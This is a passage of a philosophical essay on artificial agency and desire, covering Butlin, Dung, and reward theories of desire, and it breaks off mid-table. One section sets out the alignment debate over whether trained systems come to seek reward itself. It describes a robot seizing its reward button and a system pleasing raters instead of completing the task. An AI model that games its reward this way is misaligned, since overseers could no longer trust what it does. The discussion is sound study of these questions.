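An engineer could record the move that the trained robot makes in every state and use those moves as labels for supervised learning. If the training succeeded, the copy would behave exactly like the original. Butlin says that the original is an agent and the copy is not. Instrumental value explains the labels, but the copy's learning is not sensitive to it, because the training program only compares each output with a label.

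In a 1981 thought experiment, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that would fit into a fixed period, such as an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, however well it converses, and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

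Butlin's conditions would also exclude Block's machine, since it has learned nothing. But Block objected to how the machine works. After training, a simple Q-learner also chooses its moves by looking up numbers in a table. If a program had filled in Block's table by trial and error, with a reward for conversations that went well, the machine would apparently be an agent by Butlin's conditions, although it would still only look up lines. Anyone who considers the machine unintelligent because of how it works needs a condition on how a system works now, as well as one on its history.

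In the other thought experiment, by the philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact replica of a living man. This replica, Swampman, would answer questions and step out of the way of cars, as the original man would. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists Dretske's theory among those the case threatens, because these theories make the meaning of a mental state depend partly on its history, and Swampman's mental states have none. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. This is consistent, but it means that someone could do everything an agent does and lack agency because of events before he existed.

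Unlike Swampman, copies of trained networks are common. When developers load the same weights onto a thousand computers, each system presumably keeps whatever agency the original had, because the original's training explains its weights. But that training also helps to explain what the supervised copy does, since it determined the moves used as labels. To keep his verdict, Butlin has to say that copying a file passes on the original's history, while training a network to copy its behaviour starts a new one. He could justify this by saying that the supervised copy went through a separate round of learning with its own kind of feedback. But if the engineer used the original's Q-values as labels instead of its moves, the copy could end up with the same internal estimates of future reward, and would then differ from the original only in its history.

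Butlin supports this view by arguing that theories about what happens at the moment of choice have trouble separating DQN from AlexNet. Neither system reasons much before it produces an output, although they produce their outputs for very different reasons. The argument is not decisive, because a theory about present organisation could separate the two by what their outputs depend on, which is estimates of future reward for DQN and the probabilities of labels for AlexNet. Such a theory would have more trouble separating AlexNet from reinforcement learners that store a policy directly and keep no estimates of value.

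If Butlin is right, the engineers' training records could show which of the two robots was the agent, but a complete record of the robots' behaviour could not. An experiment on the finished robots might not show this either. *Discovering Agents* proposes a causal test based on whether a system would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different results, but if the original's policy is frozen, neither robot will adapt.

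### Learning, evolution and design

Dennett criticised Dretske for making learning a requirement for agency, because evolution or a designer could also match an internal state to the right behaviour. The usual reply is that without this requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin calls this reply simple but unsatisfying, and grants Dretske the requirement without fully defending it. His own theory weakens the reply further, because it also requires instrumental behaviour, which might be enough to exclude the thermostat. A robot programmed to move efficiently through a particular maze is harder to exclude. Butlin agrees that its outputs are instrumental, so only the learning requirement rules it out.

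The maze robot's programmer thought about where each turn would lead, so a process sensitive to instrumental value did produce the robot's behaviour, but that process took place in the programmer's head. Dennett (1993) argues in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* that intelligent design and blind selection differ only in degree. Some engineers have brilliant insights into the reasons for a design, while others work by habit and adopt a good solution if they happen to think of it. Evolution, learning or both can justify confidence that a system will respond appropriately to new circumstances. But no system, including a human being, tracks what is appropriate perfectly, and Dennett thinks it is a mistake to look for a special class of systems that really track it.

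History still matters to Dennett. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) describes a vending machine device that accepts US quarters. The machine is shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and composition, so the device accepts it too. The first acceptance counts as a correct detection if the local soft-drink company chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, but means nothing if the machine arrived by accident. The device is physically the same in both cases and has learned nothing in either.

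The selection happened outside the device, when a company chose it for a job. By the same reasoning, if engineers choose the supervised copy because it collects cans well, its function is to collect cans, as the original's is. Dennett denies that there is any deeper fact about what either device's states mean, and he says the same of people. Butlin needs a stronger claim, because the robot and its copy are supposed to differ in what they are, not just in how best to interpret them.

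The learning requirement is most convincing as a claim about autonomy. The maze robot depends on what its programmer knew, while a reinforcement learner can find a route that its designer never considered. But the learner is only partly independent, because a designer still sets its reward, inputs and actions. Dependence on a designer may therefore be a reason to call the maze robot less of an agent than the learner, but it is not an obvious reason to deny that the robot is an agent at all.

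### Agency in several dimensions

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* replaces the single question of whether a system is an agent with five dimensions. The most basic is goal-directedness, and a system must show a minimum of it in its behaviour to be an agent at all. It must aim for certain states in many kinds of situation and try to maintain them when something disturbs them. Following Dennett, Dung takes this to be an objective pattern that the intentional stance picks out. Bacteria and chess programs meet the minimum, but pocket calculators do not.

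Goal-directedness also has a higher level, which depends on how a system controls its actions internally. A system reaches this level if it represents how valuable outcomes are separately from which outcomes its actions lead to, and combines the two when it chooses an action. R-Max does this, but ordinary Q-learning stores a value for each action directly, which is closer to habit. The other four dimensions describe how a system can pursue its goals. Autonomy is the ability to function without intentional intervention by others, and it increases as the system relies more on its own learning. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a human in between, so a program that acts only in a video game has little of it. Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over time, and intentionality is the ability to act for reasons.

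Dung also wants an account of agency to be neutral about origins, so that an agent might come from evolution, engineering or some other source. This counts against flatly denying that the supervised copy is an agent. If the original meets the behavioural minimum, so does the copy. But Dung follows Butlin in counting planning towards agency only if the system has learned which actions are instrumentally useful. The copy might therefore score lower on planning than the original despite behaving identically, which fits awkwardly with neutrality about origins. Dung could reply that any process may give a system its ability to learn, but the system must then do the learning. Even so, the two robots would differ only in their agency profiles, and both would still be agents.

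Whether AI systems can act for reasons is also disputed. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that learners which use a model to search ahead can reasonably count as doing so. Dung quotes Butlin as saying that they represent facts "which count in favour of their actions, given their goals", and act on those facts. For example, R-Max walks to the kitchen because its tables record ten cans there.

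Dung replies that this is only the inner control that goal-directedness already includes. The reasons must also belong to the system, and a motor calculation in a person's brain can weigh outcomes without giving the person a reason. Dung suggests that a system would act for reasons if it had beliefs and could reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them, though there may be other ways to meet the requirement. This standard is demanding and would be a poor starting point for a theory of simpler agents. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, makes the general point that philosophers who begin with human intentional action struggle to account for more elementary forms.

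In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) proposes that the essential property of an agent, natural or artificial, is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions, representing what would happen if it acted in one way or another. This definition seems to exclude the basic Q-learner, which learns that walking is worth 9 without representing where walking leads, and to include a planner that works out the result of each move from a map it was given. Butlin, by contrast, counts the Q-learner as an agent but not the planner.

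The four criteria give different results even for simple versions of the can-collecting robot. The table below assumes that every version collects cans reliably in varied conditions, and that the supervised copy has learned only which move to make in each state.

| Version of the robot | Learned through a correlation | Learning sensitive to instrumental value | Models the outcomes of its actions | Behaviour fits a goal |
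|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Q-learner | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Planner with a supplied map | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised copy | Yes | No | No | Yes |

No two columns of the table match. An engineer who knows everything about all three robots could still be unsure which are agents, because the remaining disagreement is about which condition matters. Modelling is the best guide to whether a robot can handle a rearranged office without retraining. Butlin's condition better explains why a robot has a policy that no person chose for it.

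### What this means for language models

In 2022, Butlin judged that foundation models such as GPT-3 were not agents. These models learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word. The feedback on each prediction is the word that came next, and the prediction does not affect which text the model sees afterwards in training. The model therefore cannot learn to produce a word because of what it makes possible later. When people use the model to write long passages, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but the learning that shaped its outputs has already ended.

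Butlin nevertheless thought such models were a step towards agency, because a system that predicts text well might also predict the effects of its own outputs. To produce outputs for the sake of later ones, a language model that could foresee a user's replies would still need training in which its outputs affected its later inputs, and a way to evaluate whole conversations and choose its words accordingly.

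Developers now train leading language models in this way. After a model has learned to predict text, they give it tasks with many steps, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program. The model opens files, runs a test, reads the error message, changes the code and runs the test again. If the repaired program works, the attempt earns a reward. Opening the right file earns no reward itself, but it provides information the model needs later, much as walking gets the robot to the kitchen. Many training methods reward or penalise a whole attempt without estimating the value of each step, which makes them more like Monte Carlo control than Q-learning. Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control as sufficient, so these models are agents by his conditions.

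It is less clear whether the conditions hold for earlier chatbots such as InstructGPT, which was trained with reinforcement learning to give better answers to single prompts. If each word counts as an output, the conditions seem to hold, because early words affect later inputs and the reward covers the whole sequence. If the whole answer counts as one output, the task looks like a bandit problem, because the answer has no effect on the next prompt. This ambiguity matters much less in tasks of many steps, where the model's actions lead to inputs it did not write, such as error messages.

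Even today's models may produce some outputs that are not actions. Learning to predict text still explains much of what they produce, including most of their spelling and grammar. Reinforcement learning may explain why a model runs a test before it reports that a repair has worked. Butlin allows that some of an agent's outputs are not actions, which suggests judging each of a model's behaviours separately.

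The supervised copy also arises in practice, because developers often train a smaller model on the written output of a larger one, a technique known as distillation. Suppose the larger model learned by reinforcement to repair programs, and the smaller one learned only to predict the larger one's transcripts. The smaller model may then open the same files and run the same tests. Under Butlin's conditions, only the larger model is an agent, although a company could replace one with the other without its customers noticing. If the developers then gave the smaller model some reinforcement training, it would start to become an agent, perhaps with little change in what it did. The distinction would therefore be of little use to someone who wants to predict or control these models.

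Dung credited large foundation models with the minimal goal of predicting text accurately, but rated language models without added tools very low on two dimensions of agency, autonomy and efficacy, because they waited for a prompt and could only produce text for someone else to act on. A model that can run commands can change files directly, and may work for hours on one instruction. It is more of an agent on both dimensions, partly because of its tools, which a designer can add without retraining the model.

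A trained model could satisfy any of these accounts without having a single set of goals. Shea (2026) argues in *Representation and Agency* that engineers who want to build AI agents must give them capacities directed at consistent representations and unity of purpose, through either architecture or training, and that existing accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked this. A language model could meet Butlin's conditions in thousands of tasks and still pursue different goals from one task to another. Its developers would know that reinforcement had shaped its behaviour, but they would still have to find out what goal, if any, it pursues across all of them.

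## Whether the reward function is the agent's desire

If a system's reward function is its desire, the designer knows what the system will want before running it, and anyone else can find out by reading the code. If training produces the desire instead, the designer has to discover what it is afterwards. Choosing between these views requires an account of what desires are.

### What desires do

Philosophers mostly identify desires by their effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Desires therefore produce action only together with beliefs. If Nora wants tea, for example, she goes to the kitchen only if she thinks there is tea there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Robert Stalnaker's joint definition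 of belief and desire, in which a desire disposes someone to act in ways that would satisfy it if their beliefs were true.

A desire also has conditions of satisfaction. If Nora wants to drink a cup of tea soon, owning a cup that she never drinks will not satisfy that desire. A belief that doesn't match the world should change, whereas an unmet desire gives the person some reason to change the world. Finally, desires seem to shape learning. Dretske, whose theory of action required learning, held that what an animal desires determines which outcomes reinforce its behaviour.

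Nora may want the tea intrinsically, or for its own sake, and the kettle only instrumentally.

The action-based theory has a well-known difficulty. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He is disposed to turn radios on, but it seems wrong to say that he wants them on. Cases like this have led some philosophers to look for desire in whatever normally causes action.

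### Desire as a state of a reward system

Timothy Schroeder, later writing with Nomy Arpaly, located desire in the brain's reward system. On their reward theory of desire, scientists can discover what desire is, much as they discovered that water is H2O. Pober quotes their definition in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024), which says that to have an intrinsic desire regarding P is "to constitute P as a reward". A reward, in their sense, is anything that triggers a certain kind of learning, and it need not involve effort or pleasure. Their example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back as his partner approaches. She smiles, and his brain releases a signal that makes him more likely to step back next time. On this theory, Juan wanted the smile, or something it stood for, such as her approval.

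A reward of 1 for each can triggers this kind of learning in the can-collecting robot, so its reward function looks like a desire for cans. But Schroeder, in a passage quoted in Haas's (2022) *Reinforcement learning: A brief guide for philosophers of mind*, says that an agent that desires P must use its own capacity to represent P, and many artificial learners fail this condition. In the earlier example, the designer watches the office through a camera and sends the robot a number for tidiness, which the robot cannot perceive. Tidiness drives the robot's learning, yet on Schroeder's theory the robot does not want a tidy office because it has no representation of one.

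In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) notes a related difference between machines and animals. An engineer uses reward to tell a learner what to achieve. Nobody does this for an animal, so its brain must somehow turn the taste of an apple into a reward. The reward theory was made for creatures that do this themselves, and an engineer who wants to use it to build a desire has to supply the perception as well as the numerical reward.

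Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Schroeder and Arpaly chose the wrong state. In an experiment published in 1992, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues gave monkeys juice for pressing a lever when a light blinked. Early on, the monkeys' dopamine system produced a burst of activity when the juice arrived. Once they had learned the task, the burst came when the light blinked, and the juice produced none. Pober argues that a desire has to move an animal before it gets what it wants, so a state that registers received reward comes too late to be a desire. Pober therefore places desire in the part of the system that predicts reward.

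The two theories disagree about Homer, who remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child. He buys one and his mouth waters, but he finds it far too sweet. On the original theory, he did not want the bar, since it gave him no reward, though he may have wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed the bar had it. Pober says, more naturally, that he wanted it and was disappointed. Arpaly and Schroeder object that predictions, unlike desires, can be false. Pober answers that a desire and a belief can have the same content but call for different responses when the world doesn't match it. If it rains, I should give up my belief that it would be sunny, but I have no such reason to stop wishing it were.

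On Haas's own theory, to desire something is to attribute either reward or expected value to it, below the level of conscious thought. Drinking coffee may be rewarding in itself, whereas grinding the beans has only expected value. The theory therefore covers instrumental desires, which Schroeder deliberately left out. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that a person's values can't be fully identified with either representation.

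Translated into the parts of an artificial learner, Schroeder's theory points to the reward function, Pober's to the value function, and Haas's to both.

### Four candidates and a robot without rewards

Suppose engineers freeze the robot's policy once it has learned to walk to the kitchen, then delete its reward calculation. The robot will still walk there every morning, but if its reward function was its desire, it no longer desires anything. A defender of the reward theory can accept this and call the walk a habit, because the theory does not require desires to cause action. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the theory allows a creature that cannot move or feel to have desires, provided it can represent things and learn in the right way. But then knowing what a deployed system desires would not help predict what it will do.

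The reward signal is a weaker candidate for the agent's desire. It reaches the robot after the act, and a reward of 1 does not specify what the reward is for. At most, it indicates that something wanted has happened.

The robot does act on its value function. It compares the estimates, about 9 for walking and 5 for the lobby cans, and walks. But once the reward calculation is removed, both estimates are false. They also don't show what would satisfy the robot, because a high estimate for walking is consistent both with wanting cans and with wanting to be in the kitchen. And some learners store only a policy and have no value function.

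The remaining candidate is the learned goal, which is by definition what the trained system pursues. If it exists, it fills the first two roles of a desire well. A robot that went looking for cans after someone moved them would have a goal that could be satisfied or frustrated. The simple Q-learner would keep walking to the kitchen after the cans were gone, so it may have learned a route without acquiring a desire for anything there.

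| Candidate | Moves the frozen robot | Sets what would satisfy it | Drives learning | When a designer can know it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | No | Yes | Yes | Before training |
| Reward signal | No | No | Yes | As each number arrives |
| Value function | Yes, in a Q-learner | Only as expected reward | Yes, through its errors | After training |
| Learned goal | Yes, if there is one | Yes | Indirectly, through what the system tries | After training, by investigation |

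Reward can still influence an agent's behaviour after training ends. The writer Gwern Branwen gives an example in an online discussion, *When is reward ever the optimization target?* A network repeatedly chooses between two options, and only the left one gives a reward. Engineers freeze the network's weights and then swap the rewards. A simple network that receives no input keeps choosing left indefinitely. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can adapt without any change to its weights if it receives its past rewards as input and has learned that swaps happen. It chooses wrongly perhaps five times and then switches. If engineers fed it only zeros, it would presumably keep switching back and forth, while the simple network would still choose left. Both networks have the same reward function, but reward affects the behaviour of only the recurrent one after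 freezing.

### A reward function that learning cannot revise

The best case for specifying a desire in advance comes from an argument about moral responsibility. In a May 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada starts from the observation that either a designer or biology must supply a reward function before learning begins. The reward function establishes what the agent seeks for its own sake, and the agent uses it to learn which actions are good.

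Sripada imagines an agent whose reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. This agent might get grapes by accident, or because it does not know which path leads to the cheese. But if its value function is accurate and it makes no errors, it can only choose the actions that lead to cheese, so its preference is absolute. For example, if taking either food ends the trial and the discount factor γ is 0.9, cheese fifty steps away is worth about 0.05, which is still more than the 0 for grapes within reach.

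The agent also cannot learn to prefer grapes. Sripada argues that every learning algorithm adjusts some quantities by the standard of another. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy and the value estimates by the standard of the reward function, so nothing in the process could count as discovering that the reward function was wrong. Sripada concludes that an agent with a bad reward function is not truly responsible for the bad things it does, and that the same holds for people if they are reinforcement learners, which remains an open empirical question.

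Sripada argues that several replies fail. A bigger world leaves the constraint in place, and randomness only makes the agent less predictable. A designer could let the agent learn its reward function, but some higher-order reward function would have to govern that learning. A designer could also reward the agent for doing whatever morality requires and leave it to work out what that is, but another designer could as easily reward it for doing whatever its selfish interests require. The second agent might reason its way to a sound moral principle and have no motive to follow it.

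One reply compares the agent with someone who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. People who start with different probabilities, none of them 0 or 1, will converge on the truth given enough evidence, so perhaps agents with different rewards would converge on the right aims. Sripada answers that the probabilities correspond to value estimates, not to the reward function, because both change with learning. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which the probabilities improve, and evidence does not revise that standard either.

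This argument is persuasive about the structure of learning, but it less clearly identifies a desire, because Sripada defines competence by the reward function. Suppose a trained agent knows exactly where both foods are and walks steadily to the grapes. Sripada's definition implies that the agent is ignorant or mistaken, but it may be neither if we judge it by what it is trying to get.

Sripada adds that, in people, "reward function" is shorthand for an innate basis for becoming attached to things. A child who enjoys athletic displays and time with Dad becomes a fan of the Detroit Lions, and from then on the team's wins and losses produce reward signals. Someone who knew the child's innate basis couldn't predict the team without also knowing which one Dad supported. Similarly, the designer of the agent with a higher-order reward function would know in advance how it acquires its aims, but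 not which aims it will acquire.

### Reward as a cause of what a system wants

The agent that walks to the grapes is an unimportant exception only if training reliably produces agents that seek reward. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that there is no reason to expect training to do so. He was writing mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly so that whatever led to reward becomes more likely. On this view, reward shapes a system's thinking by strengthening some of its thoughts, and what the system ends up wanting depends on which thoughts it had for reward to strengthen.

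Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the routines that were active at the time, such as recognising and grabbing rubbish. Later the robot learns that the button delivers reward. Turner sees no reason why it should seize the button, since training never strengthened the habit of acting for the sake of the button. The robot might even avoid pressing the button, because it could foresee that doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish where it is. Turner counts a system as a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward.

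One common argument to the contrary is that training selects systems for high reward and so must produce systems that want it. Turner replies that evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet that isn't what most people mainly want. And if reward always comes with a clean floor during training, then training selects just as strongly for wanting a clean floor. Another argument cites theorems showing that learning converges on the policy with the most reward, but those theorems assume that the learner tries everything often enough. A person who learned that way would inevitably end up using cocaine, but real learners don't explore that thoroughly.

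In the discussion below the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will do better by choosing whatever it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first approach over time. Training would favour trying to complete the task only if reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which is a very strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a system that learns from human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out what will please the rater.

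Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, would have softened Turner's claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily". He argued that after a few early successes, a learner might come to want the task, the reward or both, and that it is hard to predict which. Even if wanting reward scores slightly higher, other features of the training could favour a different goal. Byrnes's version seems right, and Gwern's recurrent network supports it, since a policy-gradient method can produce a network that tracks reward. Turner has since conceded that language models have the concept of reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

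Some of the dispute is about words. A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper on the same subject, said that one can call the reward function an "objective" and still accept that it affects behaviour only by reinforcing what the system already does. But both sides treat reward-seeking as something a system might or might not learn, so if a robot does come to seek reward, that is its learned goal. Even then, it need not want what the reward function describes. A robot that wanted only the reward signal would prefer a faulty counter that registered every can twice.

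### Reward as evidence

Human beings make the problem harder, because reward seems to have two incompatible roles. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, calls this the puzzle of reward. Whatever serves as reward in people must be simple enough for an innate mechanism to produce, since it has to update their value estimates from birth. It must also be what they are ultimately trying to achieve, which can be very complicated.

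One view of human reward, nativism, is that it consists of signals from food, sex, injury and the like. On this view, science and love are only means to such signals, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced them. But people regard similar behaviour, such as compulsive scrolling, as a problem, and can sometimes resist it. The other view is that reward is the achievement of goals people have acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. But acquiring a goal seems to be a kind of learning, and learning needs a target, which the goal was supposed to provide.

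De Font-Reaulx argues that reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that the mind tries to obtain this quantity rather than the signals. Perception works in a similar way. Light on the retina informs the brain about how far away a tree is, but the resulting judgement is about the tree. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without having tasted anything. Stimulating one's own reward signals would create misleading evidence about basic value, like an optical illusion one had set up oneself.

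In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. The agent never observes u. It receives a signal o after each step, and it can either update its probabilities for the possible values of θ by Bayes' rule or feed o into ordinary temporal-difference learning as if it were the reward. The second method still arrives at the true values, in the simple case where the agent keeps a table of states, if the signal is right on average:

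E[o | s, a, s′] = u(s, a, s′)

Suppose an apple has a basic value of 3 and a slice of cake 1. If the signal for apples is 1 half the time and 5 the other half, the agent's estimate will still approach 3 because the noise averages out. In de Font-Reaulx's example of failure, the agent's real target is healthy eating but its signal tracks sugar. If that signal averages 2 for apples and 8 for cake, the estimates will approach 2 and 8 instead of the true values. Further meals won't correct them, because the signal is misleading in the same direction every time.

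It is also hard to say what makes healthy eating the target of the agent in this example. Its signals and estimates both track sugar, and it eats cake. A learner that simply pursued sugar would have the same numbers in its memory. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and treats as a separate question whether anything in the world makes the estimates accurate. His example is Kurt, who pursues holiness and whose psychology makes sense even if nothing is holy. Kurt's case works because he has a concept of holiness. The cake-eater would need something comparable, perhaps a tendency to change its estimates when it reads about nutrition.

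An engineer can specify in advance how an agent treats evidence about its target. The Bayesian version of the agent contains a written list of hypotheses about the target and a rule for how the signals it receives bear on them, so the code determines what the agent takes those signals to be evidence of. But what the agent wanted at a particular time would depend on its estimates, and so on everything that had happened to it. De Font-Reaulx and Sripada both think that learning leaves the target itself unchanged, though only Sripada identifies the target with the reward.

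### Desires that an update rule edits

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes separates reward from desire without relying on a hidden target. The argument concerns learners that plan with a model of the world and cannot consult the reward function about a plan they have not tried. They have to judge such plans with a learned value function and a learned model of reward, and Byrnes locates the agent's desires in those two structures.

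Byrnes pictures the rule that updates an agent's desires as a demon inside the agent's head. The demon understands only the reward signal and the strength of those desires. If the agent wanted an outcome by 10 points and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about. The agent and demon together maximise reward, roughly speaking, but the agent alone pursues whatever it wants after the demon's edits.

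What an agent comes to want depends partly on the order in which it learns what predicts reward. A child learns early on that candy predicts a certain reward, and years later that signals in the brain predict it too. By then the child already expects the reward, so there is no prediction error left to correct, and the desire stays attached to candy. This gives Turner's conclusion a mechanism. Byrnes still expects that some credit will occasionally go to the reward signal itself, and that agents may want it a little, along with other things.

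Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* gives an example that bears directly on Sripada's cheese. Many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicts. Byrnes says that the reward function would rate the drug as good, but the value function rates it as bad and determines the choice. Some people go further and take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids, to bring their rewards into line with what they already want. Sripada could reply that these people are protecting larger rewards, such as their health and their families, or that their estimate of the drug is inaccurate. The second reply would attribute their refusal to ignorance, which is strange, since they refuse the drug because they know what it does.

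Byrnes also considers pausing the demon, so that an agent stops adjusting before it exploits every flaw in its reward function. The frozen robot is the extreme case, because its engineers have dismissed the demon altogether and it keeps whatever desires it had at that moment.

On this account, a designer can decide in advance which structures will hold the agent's desires and what rule will edit them, and can point to those structures in the computer's memory. The content of the desires is harder to specify in advance, because they will be attached to items in the agent's model of the world, which Byrnes expects to be a mass of unlabelled items that refer to one another.

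### A desire written in words

Some systems have desires that can be read from the start, though these do not come from a reward function. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, in which a program stores observations and goals as sentences and has a language model plan from them. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most leading theories of desire, the agent wanted the party, because the stored sentence has a clear meaning and helps to cause behaviour that suits it.

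The sentence about the party also passes the test that the reward function failed. Deleting it before the agent makes its plans would presumably stop the invitations, whereas deleting the can-collecting robot's reward function after training changes nothing. So a designer can sometimes write down a desire in advance.

Even so, the model that processes the sentence has dispositions from training, which may lead it to interpret the sentence oddly or to abandon the party when something else comes up. The designer knows what the sentence says, but training determines whether the agent wants a party or wants to look helpful to whoever wrote the sentence.

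## Recognising an agent from a record of its behaviour

Designers who cannot work out a system's goals from its training can watch what it does instead. They then need a way to infer its goals from a record of what it did.

### Torpedoes and greyhounds

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed studying animals and machines by the same method. An observer records what an object does to its surroundings and how this depends on what affects the object, and ignores how it works inside. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

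"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". It defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A torpedo that homes in on a ship meets this definition. A clock does not, although its maker had a purpose, because it isn't moving towards any final condition. A gun doesn't either, because people can fire it at random.

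The torpedo relies on negative feedback. The signals it receives from the ship vary with how far off course it is, and it steers to reduce the error. A badly adjusted machine of this kind overshoots, corrects too strongly and swings more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same kind of swinging in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, who spill a glass of water when they lift it. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this sort of feedback.

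"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that its definition of purposeful behaviour, as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, is vague. It defends the definition by pointing to voluntary action, where it treats purpose as a physiological fact: someone who decides to drink selects the purpose, and the muscles follow automatically. But this defence relies on what happens inside a person, which the paper's own method tells the observer to ignore.

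The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the definition in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). His main objection was that whatever an object does, it ends up in some relation to other things. A clock, for example, eventually stops at a particular time and place. If any such relation can be the goal, then all behaviour is purposeful, and an observer has no grounds for picking one relation over another. Ponce (1978) sets out the dispute in *La definición de sistemas teleológicos*.

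In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with the example of a greyhound track where a mechanical greyhound with sensors and controls chases the mechanical hare alongside live dogs. Anyone who watches enough races in different conditions will find that the path of every dog, including the machine, depends on the hare, but the hare's path does not depend on the dogs. They now required a purposeful object to be coupled to its goal in this way, by receiving signals that change its course. This excludes the clock, because nothing about the place where it stops guides it there.

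This account is better, but it requires more evidence. To show that the dogs depend on the hare, an observer must compare races in which the hare ran differently. Taylor still objected that the same behaviour can serve different purposes, and that an automaton might act exactly like an animal without being one. Ponce agrees that an observer cannot determine an object's goal from behaviour alone. He also doubts that goal-directed behaviour requires negative feedback, since childbirth seems directed at an end but runs on positive feedback.

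### Two rival descriptions

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg ask whether a goal explains the record of a system's behaviour better than a description without one, rather than just whether the system may be interpreted as having a goal. The record consists of the system's inputs, x, and outputs, y, at each step.

A device, in their sense, is a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next output. The observer doesn't know which rule the system follows, and so takes a weighted average, or mixture, over all the rules under consideration. An agent is a system that approximately maximises some reward function, u. For agents, the observer averages over possible reward functions:

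M_d(y|x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y|x)

M_g(y|x) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y|x)

Here d(y|x) is the probability that device d would produce the recorded outputs given those inputs, π_u(y|x) is the same probability for an agent with reward function u, and the weights w in each mixture add up to 1. The observer starts by giving each mixture a probability of one half. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then

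P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y|x) / [M_d(y|x) + M_g(y|x)]

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices react only to the kind of cell in front of them and to their own last move. With six kinds of cell and four moves, that makes 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible fixed rules. The devices may also be partly random, so the observer averages over all possible probabilities of the four moves in each situation. If a device has been in one situation n times and made the four moves n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ times, that situation contributes a factor of

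3! · n₁! · n₂! · n₃! · n₄! / (n + 3)!

The agent mixture uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Orseau and colleagues considered four goals, one for each balloon, and calculated the best moves for each goal from every cell. They assumed that an agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, then averaged the probability of the whole sequence of moves over every ε from 0 to 1. If each of the T moves in a sequence was the only best move available, that average is 1/(T + 1).

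Suppose the can-collecting robot is on a similar grid, with cans in four places. It has just moved right, and it now goes three cells right, four up and three right to reach a can. The cell ahead is always empty, but walls elsewhere make each move the only best one. If an agent's goal were to reach this can, it would make these ten moves with probability 1/11. This goal has weight 1/4, so M_g is about 1/44, ignoring a small contribution from the other goals.

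If the robot were a device, it would have been in two situations. After moving right with an empty cell ahead, it moved right five times and up once, which gives 3! · 5! · 1! / 9! = 1/504. After moving up with an empty cell ahead, it moved up three times and right once, which gives 3! · 3! · 1! / 7! = 1/140. Multiplying these gives M_d = 1/70,560. The odds in favour of an agent are therefore about 1,600 to 1, mainly because the robot turned twice when nothing in front of it would explain a device turning.

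### What the grid experiments found

Orseau and colleagues report their results as negative log likelihoods, −ln M, so a lower number means a better description. The odds below are calculated from the difference between the two numbers.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
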